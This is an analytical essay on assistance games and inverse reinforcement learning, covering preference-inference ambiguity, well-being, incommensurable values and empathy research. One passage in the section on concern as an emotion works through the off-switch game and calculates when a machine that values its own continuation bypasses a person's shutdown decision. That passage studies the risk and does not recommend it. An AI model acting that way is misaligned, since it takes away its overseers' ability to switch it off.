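Assistance games use the first formula for good reason. Nobody can write θ\* into a machine without knowing it, and a machine built with the goal of making staples for someone would go on making them after her tastes had changed. But the first formula doesn't specify what the person wants, so the machine's belief must supply it. Keeping R fixed fixes only the description of the goal, and the human model determines what that description refers to.

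A defender can answer that people are in the same position. Batson defined empathic concern as a response to another's *perceived* welfare, and a parent who gives a child the wrong medicine by mistake still cares about the child. This is a fair reply to the claim that a misinformed machine doesn't care at all. But a parent can also notice that they have been misreading the child's complaints and start to read them differently. In the basic assistance game, the machine can revise its belief about θ but not the model of the person it uses to do so.

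### A misread habit

The office-supply game shows how far the two kinds of caring can diverge. The example below was calculated for this report using payoffs from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who did not consider this case.

A woman has θ = 0.2, so a paperclip is worth 0.2 to her and a staple 0.8. She makes two paperclips anyway, because she has always made paperclips at that desk. The machine assumes an expert, someone who always takes the larger immediate reward. Under that assumption, two paperclips are possible only if θ is above 0.5. The machine's belief becomes uniform from 0.5 to 1, with a mean of 0.75, and it compares its options accordingly:

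| The machine makes | What it expects this to be worth to her | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 22.5 | 72 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 67.5 | 18 |

It makes 90 paperclips. Had it never watched her, it would have made 50 of each, so the observation cost her 32.

Another machine that knows θ is 0.2 and wishes her ill would look for the option worth least to her and also make 90 paperclips. Nobody could tell the two machines apart by what they produce. The well-meaning machine would switch to staples if it learned the true value of θ, but this difference helps her only if the machine can learn it.

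More observation of the same kind doesn't bring the estimate closer to the true value. If she makes two paperclips every day, a machine that assumes expert choice learns nothing after the first day. A machine that assumes a noisily rational person with β = 1 becomes steadily more confident in the wrong conclusion. Its mean for θ is about 0.65 after one day and about 0.91 after ten. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any behaviour in which every act has some chance of occurring has a reward function that rationalises it. A wrong model of behaviour therefore still produces a well-defined reward, which need not be the person's own, and the calculation doesn't break down in a way that would alert anyone.

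With the same payoff function, prior and evidence, changing the human model changes what the machine does for her. Suppose it assigns probability h to her making two paperclips from habit, whatever she wants, and otherwise expects her to choose like an expert. After seeing two paperclips, its mean for θ is (0.75 + 0.25h)/(1 + h). When h is below 7/11, or about 64%, it still makes 90 paperclips. Above that it makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her instead of 18.

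### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine can't learn both what a person wants and the model of that person from behaviour alone, however long it watches.

They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation. It covers everything that lies between wanting and doing, including errors, biases and habits. A pair (p, R) fits the person if

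p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy, π, perfectly, to separate this problem from the ordinary difficulty of gathering data. The observer can predict everything the person will do, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

Many pairs still fit. Someone who valued paperclips and chose well would make two paperclips, as the woman did. So would someone who valued staples and always chose the worst option, or someone who made two paperclips regardless of what they valued. The general proof pairs any reward function with a planner that follows the rule "return π, whatever the reward". That pair fits, so the behaviour rules out no reward function.

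The most troubling alternative reverses both signs. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A person who pursues their goals with some skill behaves exactly like a person with the opposite goals who fails at them to the same degree. Suppose a machine considers only these two possibilities and gives the true one probability q. The reward it expects from an act a is

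q · R(a) + (1 − q) · (−R(a)) = (2q − 1) · R(a).

If q is above one half, the machine ranks all acts as the person would. If q is below one half, it ranks them in reverse order, and at one half it has no preference between helping and harming. Both possibilities predict the same behaviour, so observing her behaviour never changes q. Whether the machine helps her therefore depends on the designer's prior, even though its instruction is the same in every case.

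Inverse reinforcement learning has long involved some ambiguity, most of it less dangerous than mistaking a reward R for −R. Adding a constant to every reward, for instance, doesn't change how a person ranks outcomes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which an observer with the right model of behaviour can still recover the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. Rewards that differ in this way lead to the same optimal policy in the environment where the observer learned them, so a machine that picks the wrong one still behaves well there, whereas a machine that picks −R does not.

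Scientists also have theories that no data can separate. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival that makes identical predictions. A physicist can use either, since only the predictions matter. But an assistant has to help a person as well as predict what she will do, and two theories that predict all the same behavior may have different implications for what would help her.

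### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They found three pairs that fit any policy π and are about as simple as any pair can be:

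- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the act that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the act with the largest immediate reward.
- The person hates everything they do. Both signs in the previous pair are reversed.

The proof starts with the shortest pair that fits the person. One brief instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns that pair into the policy π, and another turns π into any of the three pairs above. Each of those three is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair, in any programming language that can express such instructions briefly. Reversing two signs is also a brief instruction, so the true pair and its reversal have nearly the same length, and which is shorter may depend on the language.

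These explanations would guide an assistant poorly. Nothing it did would count as help if the person's reward were zero, and it would have to treat every mistake the person made as something they wanted if the reward were for doing whatever π prescribes.

To show that simplicity actively favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the pair that people would consider reasonable to be longer than these three. They conjecture that it is, citing the detail that a full account of human bias would need. For example, experimenters have shown that thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the strength of each such effect. Judgements about which choices are rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and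 in the same individual after an argument.

This part of the case is weaker than the rest. A complicated pair might still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, and then the three artificial pairs, which contain π, would be slightly longer than the true one. The sign reversal would still remain, because it is about as long as the true pair however complicated that pair is.

### Assumptions from outside the data

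Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving machines some of the assumptions people use to judge each other's wishes and mistakes, rather than giving up on learning what people want. People make these judgments all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are more plausible.

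The designer can rule out the reversed signs by making the weak assumption that people choose better options over worse ones more often than not. This puts q above one half, so the machine ranks acts in the right order. The noisily rational model already includes this assumption whenever β is positive. The impossibility result therefore shows that an assistance game can identify θ only with the help of a human model that no amount of behaviour can confirm.

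Excluding other errors takes more information. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic possibility in which a designer labels a few examples, such as an instance of bias or of someone failing to think of an option, and the machine generalises from them. It can then read psychology papers and novels as information about what people want. Without those labels, a text is just more behaviour. The machine could predict that someone would write it without taking any of it as true.

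The pessimistic possibility is that the labels don't generalise, because preferences and biases are too tangled together. Armstrong thinks that a bias towards an arbitrary number is formally very close to a taste for certain foods, and that some moral preferences use the same mechanisms as disgust. More intelligence wouldn't solve this problem, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on the wrong labels. Which possibility is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and the impossibility theorem isn't evidence either way.

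In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects to supplying any assumptions. Someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. An assistance game assumes that the person has a utility function and uses the choice to estimate it. Spizzirri thinks this only moves the gap between what is and what ought to be, which the philosopher David Hume argued no set of facts can close. Armstrong and Mindermann also draw the comparison with Hume.

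The comparison is weaker than it appears. Whether the woman at the desk wants staples is plausibly a fact about her, even if her behavior doesn't reveal it, and a machine could get that fact right without settling what anyone ought to want. But a designer who supplies normative assumptions concedes the objection, because the machine then aims at what the person wants according to assumptions the designer chose.

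### Learning people's biases from data

Another reply is to assume as little as possible and learn the rest from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a wrong assumption can mislead a machine. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A machine that assumed the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that they enjoy long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

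Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, planned around temptation, or over- or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve. The machine inferred a reward from their behaviour, and the researchers measured what share of the maximum true reward it could then collect.

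Learning the planner required two assumptions. One was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. The other was either that the machine knows the true reward in some of them, or that the person is close to optimal. To use the second version, the researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted planner and reward together to fit the observed behaviour. The averages over all twelve kinds of people were:

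| How the machine got its planner | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that everyone is optimal | 67% |
| Assumed that everyone is noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it with the reward, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned it with the reward, with no such start | 3% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. When the simulated person was optimal, the machine without a sensible starting point learned almost nothing about what that person wanted, yet it predicted 72% of their moves in new grids. The machine with the optimal start predicted only 64%.

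The rows above it show that learning a person's biases can beat assuming the wrong ones, but Shah and colleagues were cautious because the network was an imperfect planner. An exact planner recovered 98% of the reward from people who were optimal, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. The exact planner recovered only 9% from people who were noisily rational, so exact planning helps only when its assumption about the person is right.

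Later work has reduced the loss from approximation. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit planner. The model comes close to the maximum on the earlier benchmark. In simulated robot tasks, it infers rewards from even very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allow. It can also learn from gestures that point to a goal without achieving it.

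Such a method needs data that pair behaviour with known rewards and come from the same distribution as the behaviour the machine will later interpret. Researchers can collect such data in a laboratory by telling volunteers which object to reach for. For the choices that matter most to people, somebody would first have to say what the right labels are. A machine trained on office workers who had been told what to make might learn how often habit overrides instructions. That would help the woman at the desk, but less so if her work habits differed from theirs.

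To learn what a person wants, a machine needs a model that matches the person, whether or not the person is rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about their preferences. An over-optimistic person goes for the larger reward, and an observer who knows about the optimism learns which one it is. In the Minecraft experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, assistants did worst when they were trained with simulated people who were rational or nearly so.

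### Evidence beyond behaviour

The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, but people also have thoughts and motives. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls rather than folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he holds the winning cards. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites.

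Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell the two versions apart. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the observer has to know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her chance of winning. Activity in a human brain has no labels, so the observer must work out which activity represents what. Watching Alice in other games, for instance when she knows Bob's hand, would help in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that an observer who draws the obvious conclusion from those games is already relying on many normative assumptions.

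An observer could also use evolutionary history to work out how people plan, if apparent biases were good solutions in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this very hard, and they reject the assumption it would also require, that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin made the more practical suggestion that a machine could compare what people do with what they approve of, and treat the differences as signs of bias. People often disapprove of their own actions, and they seem to favour the near future more in their actions than in their considered judgements. The method relies on its own assumption that a person's preferences stay the same between acting and approving while the biases change, but it gives the machine two imperfect sources of evidence about θ instead of one.

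The office-supply game shows how a second source of evidence can help. Suppose the woman makes her two paperclips and then says she would rather have staples. The machine assumes that she is noisily rational with β = 1 and that such remarks are true 90% of the time. After seeing only the paperclips, it put the probability that she prefers staples at about 28%, and the remark raises this to about 78%. Making 90 staples now has an expected value of 53, which is higher than the value of making 50 of each, so the machine makes the staples and she gets 72. The machine's model of her speech is good enough to make up for its model of her work habits, which is as wrong as before.

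The remark comes too late for a machine that assumed expert choice, because it has already used the paperclips to rule out every θ below 0.5 permanently. Even the more flexible machine depends on the 90%, which is also part of the human model. If she were inclined to say she wants staples because her employer makes them, the machine would need to know that before it could learn anything from what she said.

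## The case that maximising someone's reward is not concern for them

Even if a machine had a perfect model of a person and so avoided the misreadings described so far, some philosophers and neuroscientists would deny that it cared about her. Some argue that concern is an emotion or depends on one. Others argue that concern is for a person's good, which may differ from what she prefers, or that her values may not combine into a single reward. Defenders of assistance games can answer each argument by pointing to what the machine does, but some of these answers are better than others.

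### The dimensions of altruism

In *Varieties of Altruism* (2010), the philosopher Philip Kitcher treats altruism as something that varies in several ways at once. On his account, someone is altruistic when she brings her own desires closer to what she takes another person to want, and doesn't do so in the hope of gaining by it. Altruists differ in how strongly they respond, to whom, and in which situations. They also differ in how well they foresee the effects of their actions on others and how well they read what others want. An assistance game has a setting for each:

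| Dimension | In an assistance game | Where the setting comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of response | The person's reward is the machine's whole payoff | The designer |
| Range of people | The one person in the game | The designer |
| Range of situations | Every state in S | The designer |
| Foresight | The transition probabilities T | The designer, though a real machine would have to learn much of this |
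| Reading the other person | The human model and the belief b | The designer supplies the model, and the machine learns b |

The strength of the response can be written as a concern weight λ, in an objective of the form

(1 − λ) · (own payoff) + λ · (the other's payoff).

Pure self-interest has λ = 0, and an assistance game sets λ = 1. Few people come near λ = 1, but the machine sacrifices nothing by it because it has no other payoff to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a human parallel, in which a man too ill to use his theatre ticket calls the box office so that somebody else can have it. His act is purely altruistic, and he sacrifices nothing by it.

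The machine responds strongly, but only to the person's reward. Anyone outside the game counts only as far as they figure in that reward.

Kitcher's account compares what an altruist wants with what she would have wanted if nobody else were affected. That comparison fits this machine awkwardly, because the machine would have no goal without the person it assists. Kitcher's dimensions of altruism describe how much weight the machine gives that person's reward and how well it infers what she wants. They don't settle whether giving a quantity that much weight amounts to caring about someone.

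### Concern as an emotion

Batson's empathic concern is an emotion that produces a goal, the other person's welfare. The machine has the goal but not the emotion. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, consider this kind of gap dangerous. They argue that work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it has concentrated on understanding emotions and performing the right responses, and has neglected feeling. They think preventing such behaviour requires AI that is "artificially vulnerable" and fully empathic.

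One of these researchers is the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio of the University of Southern California. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, the university's account of the work, explains the reasoning. Human sociopaths feel little or no concern for other people's pain. They learn to respond to emotions only intellectually, which does little to stop them from harming others. Developers who train a chatbot to predict feelings and produce sympathetic words give it the same skill.

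Damasio and Kingson Man outlined the remedy in 2019. A designer would give the machine internal variables that represent its own "integrity" or "health", and have it try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset this balance and good actions would stabilise it.

The diagnosis fits a machine that reads people well and has λ = 0, but in an assistance game the machine shares the person's payoff. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI has to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". A shared payoff has this effect, because whatever lowers the person's reward lowers the machine's by the same amount, so a defender of assistance games could use Damasio's sentence to describe the design.

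The comparison with sociopaths also counts against vulnerability as the remedy. As Crable points out, human sociopaths fear repercussions for themselves. They are already vulnerable, but they lack a connection between other people's harm and their own. A designer who gave a machine a fragile internal state would still have to build that connection, and could have written it directly into the machine's payoff without the fragile state.

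Giving the machine something of its own to protect can also lead it to bypass the person, and the off-switch game lets us calculate when. In the earlier example, acting at once was worth −2 and waiting for the person's decision was worth 6. Now suppose being switched off lowers the machine's reward by v. She presses the switch 40% of the time, so waiting is worth 6 − 0.4v to the machine, while acting at once is still worth −2. If v is above 20, the machine bypasses her. A designer could leave shutdown out of the variables, but that would remove the vulnerability most like an animal's.

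Experiments with chatbots give some support to the worry about performed sympathy. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the same university, found that chatbots take on psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas with only a little prompting, and often go further than the prompt. When she prompts them to be strongly prosocial, they turn out "just kind of neutral". A sympathetic manner therefore seems easy to displace. But nobody built these chatbots to maximise a particular person's reward, so the result is weak evidence about a machine that does.

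Some philosophers object to the missing emotion whatever its effects on behaviour. On the sentimentalist view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compassion is the fitting response to suffering, just as grief is the fitting response to a death even though it can't undo the loss. Someone who feels nothing and offers no help is at fault mainly for being indifferent, and only secondarily for not helping. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, thought that people who help because they enjoy spreading joy deserve praise, but he reserved esteem for those who help from duty. The machine would meet neither standard, because it has no feelings and doesn't act from duty.

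The defender can reply that they are promising only how the machine will behave, not that it will feel anything. This does not rebut the sentimentalist's point, but it does answer the prediction that a machine without emotions must behave like a sociopath, at least where the machine's payoff really is the person's reward. *Tool or Companion?* (2026), an article on the psychological risks of conversational AI, describes how users come to mistake simulated empathy for genuine emotional responsiveness. A company that encouraged this mistake could not honestly give the defender's reply, because it would be promising feeling as well as behaviour.

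### Wanting her good for her sake

The philosopher Stephen Darwall suggested in *Empathy, Sympathy, Care* (Darwall, 1998) that people have the concept of well-being because they can care for one another. *Welfare and Rational Care* (Darwall, 2002) builds on this by defining what is good for someone as what one ought to want for her insofar as one cares about her.

Darwall separates wanting someone's good for its own sake from wanting it for *her* sake. John Stuart Mill thought that people can come to desire wealth for itself because they associate it with other things they want. A desire for somebody's welfare could arise in the same way, or from a whim, without any concern for the person. The payoff in an assistance game looks like such a desire. It makes the person's reward the machine's ultimate goal, which meets Batson's condition, but the goal does not come from any attachment to her.

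For Darwall, the difference shows in how we react. When someone we care about suffers, we are sad on her behalf, whereas an unfulfilled desire for her welfare would explain only disappointment or frustration. Care also brings "dispositions to attend". A friend may notice that something is wrong before considering what it could be. Because this part of care affects behaviour, a defender can't dismiss it as a matter of feeling. The machine attends to whatever would change its estimate of θ or its choice of act, and its designer decided in advance which possibilities it can consider. Better engineering might add more possibilities, but a fixed payoff doesn't do so by itself.

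Darwall's other distinction, between a person's good and what she values or prefers, is more damaging. He argues that the two differ even when her preferences are rational. If they didn't, pursuing what she valued most could never leave her worse off on balance, so self-sacrifice would be possible only through weakness of will. Parents, for example, invest in things that will benefit their children only after the parents are dead. And a depressed person may prefer isolation and sleep because he doubts that he is worth caring about, even though he knows that he would enjoy an evening with friends and benefit more from it.

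Darwall uses "empathy" for imagining how things seem to another person, and "sympathy" for the view of someone who cares about her. If we empathise with a person in a deep depression, we imagine how worthless she feels, whereas if we sympathise, she and her welfare seem important to us. A machine in an assistance game that accurately infers her preferences and adopts them as its payoff also adopts her low opinion of her own welfare, so it fails to give her what a caring friend would.

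Maximising a person's reward can differ from concern for her even when she is in good health. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates welfare preferences, which concern only the person's own good, from all-things-considered preferences, which include her moral views and her concern for others. If the reward parameter θ describes her all-things-considered preferences, a machine may help her ruin her health for a cause. That might be the right thing to do, but it serves her values at the expense of her welfare.

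A defender can reply that nothing in the mathematics requires θ to describe preferences. It could describe her well-being, provided that the human model says how well-being affects behaviour. Suppose that a woman's evening with friends would be worth either 4 more to her than an evening alone or 4 less. From what it knows about people in her situation, the machine thinks company would be better for her with probability 0.8. Then she stays at home. What the machine concludes depends on how it connects her good with her choices:

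| The machine's human model | Probability that company would be better for her |
|---|---|
| Before it sees her choice | 80% |
| She chooses what is good for her, with some noise (β = 1) | 7% |
| The same, with an 80% chance that depression keeps her at home regardless | 76% |

The machine leaves her alone under the simpler model but suggests that she see a friend under the other. So an assistance game can aim at a person's good even when her behaviour points to a different goal, and Darwall's distinction doesn't rule out the design.

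But this repair changes the game. In the original version, the person knows θ and the machine doesn't, but if θ is her well-being, she may not know it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman absorbed in philosophy who says she studies it because the questions matter, and who finds it strange to think of her studies as part of her own good. She may be wrong about that, and others who care about her could reasonably think so. A machine therefore can't assume that she knows θ and can teach it.

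Her behaviour also becomes weaker evidence once the machine allows for depression. In the table, her decision to stay at home then moves its estimate by only four percentage points, and most of its conclusion comes from what it assumed about company and well-being before it saw her. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the general point that correcting recorded preferences requires a judgement about what is good or reasonable, which has to come from outside the preferences. Its examples include economists' attempts to set aside choices made under addiction, and proposals for "laundered" preferences from which biases have been removed.

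More facts may not settle what is good for someone. Darwall imagines a novelist who is happy because he believes his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. A designer who wants θ to stand for well-being has to take a side. Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, so the designer must also decide whether a person's contentment with very little reflects what is good for them or results from having had no alternatives.

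There is still a case for relying on preferences. Darwall contrasts care with respect, which responds to what a person considers good from her own point of view. A toddler's refusal of broccoli matters to a caring parent only as evidence about the child's good, such as how frustrating the meal would be. Once the child is a competent adult, his wishes count in their own right, and a parent who still considered only his good would be paternalistic. Darwall therefore thinks that theories built on satisfying preferences make more sense as expressions of equal respect than of benevolence.

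By that standard, Russell's machine, which aims to realise human preferences, resembles a respectful servant more than a caring friend. Even the likeness to respect is imperfect. In Darwall's account, a person's values give *her* reasons to promote them and give others reasons to let her do so, but the machine promotes them itself, as effectively as it can. A designer who calls this concern needs either to show that satisfying the person's preferences is good for her or to replace them with an account of her good. The argument from well-being therefore sets a requirement for the designer, but it doesn't prove that an assistance game can't meet it.

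### When there is no single reward to serve

Both versions of the game, with θ as her preferences or as her well-being, assume that her values can be put on one scale. Spizzirri denies this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable: they can't be ranked by a common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. Spizzirri argues that if Berlin is right, any such function must suppress real conflicts with arbitrary weights, switch between orderings, or leave some values out.

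*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the classic case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student to explain how an incommensurable choice differs from a tie. The student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Suppose he finds neither option better, and then joining becomes slightly better because he could contribute a little more to the fight. If the options had been tied, he would now prefer to join. He still has no preference, so they weren't tied.

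No reward function can reproduce this pattern. Let A and B be the original options and A⁺ the improved version of A. If neither A nor B scores higher, R(A) = R(B). Since A⁺ is better than A, R(A⁺) > R(A), and so R(A⁺) > R(B). The machine must therefore rank A⁺ above B, although the student doesn't prefer it.

The obvious reply is that an assistance game already allows for several rewards, since the machine holds a belief over many values of θ. To see what that achieves, suppose that joining scores 10 for France and 0 for his mother, and that staying scores 0 and 10. The small improvement raises the score for France to 11. The machine considers two weights for France equally likely, 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest of the weight going to his mother:

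| Weight on France | Joining | Joining, slightly improved | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

The machine maximises the average, so the small improvement is enough to make it favour joining. Uncertainty about θ has only produced another single scale. The machine might still ask the student before acting, as it would with Alice's pie, and it would be right to. But it would ask to find out which weight was correct, when by hypothesis neither is.

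The mistake shows up afterwards. If the student joins, a machine that assumes expert choice concludes that his weight on France was 0.6 all along, and it may settle his next conflict between country and family without asking. According to Wang, a person who makes such a choice may have had a preference, picked arbitrarily, or formed a new preference by deliberating. Records of behaviour don't show which of these happened.

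Wang suggests a different way of using several rewards, based on a model by Hájek and Rabinowicz in which options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. The machine would have several reward functions with slightly different weights, and it would count one option as better only if every function scored it higher. In the example, the two functions rank the options differently both before and after the improvement, so the machine correctly treats the choice as hard. Both would rank joining higher only if its score for France rose above 15. Wang offers this as a conceptual sketch and doesn't test whether it is practical.

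A machine that registers a hard choice must still decide what to do about it. Spizzirri objects that methods with several objectives only postpone the problem, because a machine that has to act must apply some weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking every time doesn't scale. The objection is weaker against an assistant, which has someone to ask, than against a machine that works alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that recognises hard choices, helps the person make an informed decision, and remains agnostic about which option is best. The student's friends might do the same out of concern for him. But Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its passenger would defeat its purpose and create new hazards.

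How much of this applies to ordinary assistance depends on how common hard choices are and what makes them hard. A minority of philosophers hold that the student has a correct answer but doesn't know it. If they are right, a belief over θ adequately models his situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward is often reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Making staples and paperclips is surely another such setting. The argument from incommensurable values is strongest against a general assistant that helps someone across her whole life. There it rules out a payoff expressed as one number, but a machine that used Wang's rule could still have her good as its only aim.

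## Whether understanding and caring vary independently

Arguments for and against assistance games both treat understanding a person and caring about her as separate quantities. If they are, an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, and changing one doesn't change the other. People sometimes have one without the other, but asking them to imagine someone's feelings tends to make them care more. A designer can keep the two separate in a machine, though this involves a tradeoff, and they become linked again when the machine has to consider more than one person.

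### Evidence from patients

Brain injuries can help test whether understanding and caring vary independently, because an injury may destroy one ability and spare another. *Two systems for empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, 2009) compared 34 healthy people with 30 patients. Eleven patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes. Eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, further to the side, and eleven had damage outside the frontal lobes. Everyone completed Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index. They also read stories and said what one character knew about another's thoughts, and matched emotion words to 52 photographs of eyes.

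The average scores on three of the index's scales, which here run from −14 to 14, were:

| Group | Perspective-taking | Empathic concern | Personal distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | −2.50 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| Inferior frontal damage | 5.62 | 6.32 | 0.09 |
| Damage elsewhere | 2.60 | 3.20 | −5.40 |
| Healthy | 5.10 | 6.00 | −0.50 |

The researchers averaged scores for perspective-taking and fantasy to measure cognitive empathy, and scores for concern and distress to measure emotional empathy. They reported that patients with ventromedial damage did worse on cognitive empathy and on the stories, while patients with inferior frontal damage did worse on emotional empathy and on recognising emotions. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and take it as evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

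The study by Shamay-Tsoory and her colleagues is weak evidence about concern. On the concern scale alone, the groups did not differ reliably (P = 0.08), and the patients with inferior frontal damage had the highest average. Those patients' combined score for concern and distress works out at 3.2, against 2.75 for healthy people, which is hard to reconcile with the reported deficit. The patients who had trouble with perspective-taking had the lowest concern, so if anything the two were low together. Shamay-Tsoory and her colleagues also accept that a double dissociation shows only that two processes can be separated, and that the two kinds of empathy may partly overlap.

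Other work on ventromedial damage suggests that patients lose concern as well as understanding. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a bargaining game for money. People without this damage gave more to partners they believed were suffering, but the patients did not.

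Scheffer and colleagues tested whether patients with ventromedial damage avoid empathy when given the choice. On each of 40 trials, participants saw a photograph of a child refugee and chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients with ventromedial damage chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for 12 patients with other injuries and 37% for 16 healthy people, but the differences were not reliable. Earlier studies had found that such patients read emotions poorly, so they may still be willing to empathize even when they do it badly. But the researchers didn't measure how well these patients read emotions, and choosing to think about a child's feelings is not the same as wanting to help the child.

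Psychopathy is the usual example of understanding without caring. *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population*, a review, describes it as a problem with affective empathy that leaves cognitive empathy intact, and describes autism as the reverse. But Scheffer and colleagues summarise experiments in which offenders with psychopathy showed no spontaneous empathy but did show it when the experimenters encouraged it. These offenders may be able to respond to other people's feelings but not be inclined to. If so, knowing what others feel still does not guarantee caring about it, but a change in what someone attends to might produce concern.

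### Imagining how someone feels

Batson's experiments tested this possibility in ordinary people. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* summarises one he ran with Early and Salvarani, in which participants listened to a radio interview with a person in serious need. Some were told to stay objective, some to imagine how they would feel in that situation, and some to imagine how the person felt. Both kinds of imagining led to more empathic emotion and more altruistic motivation than staying objective, but imagining oneself in the situation also led to more personal distress.

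In later experiments, participants decided who would do a desirable task and who would do a neutral one. Those who had imagined the other person's feelings were more likely to give that person the better task than participants who had not been told to imagine anything, but those who had imagined themselves in the other person's place were no more likely to do so.

Toi and Batson tested whether people who imagine someone's suffering help only to relieve their own discomfort. They used a recording about Carol, a student who had broken both legs and fallen behind in her course. Some listeners expected to see her in class afterwards, and others expected never to see her. Among listeners who had stayed objective, fewer offered help when they could avoid her. Those who had imagined her feelings helped at similar rates in both cases, which suggests that they wanted to improve her situation and not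 merely to feel better themselves.

Instructions to take another person's perspective can have a modest effect on empathic emotion. In an experiment in *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, people who took a suffering person's perspective reported average empathic emotion of 5.15, against 4.79 for people who considered the events from a distance, a standardised difference of 0.30. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, someone from the first group would report more emotion than someone from the second about 58% of the time. The instruction also changed what people wanted for the sufferer. The first group expressed *less* desire to save the person's life, 3.90 against 4.51, apparently because they cared more about ending the suffering.

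So in people, understanding and caring are not independent. Davis's correlations of about .3 between the two scales suggested a link, and the experiments show that it is partly causal. But telling listeners to imagine someone's feelings directs their attention to those feelings without ensuring that they judge them correctly, so none of these results show that a more *accurate* picture of another person produces more concern.

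### Why a better model need not bring concern

If imagining other people's feelings makes humans care, a machine that modelled people well enough might come to care about them too. In a 2023 essay, Beren Millidge proposed a mechanism for this. A brain has to learn to predict how rewarding situations will be, including ones it has never met. It represents its own happiness and someone else's in similar ways, so after learning to predict reward from its own happiness, it may also predict reward from the other person's. Empathy would then be a side effect of learning, and evolution would not have needed to add it separately.

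Byrnes, in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that the spillover would not last. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because the two look alike, but will find out at the first bite. Similarly, eating tofu fills a person up, but watching a friend eat it does not. A brain that can tell these two situations apart, as every adult's can, will learn to value them separately.

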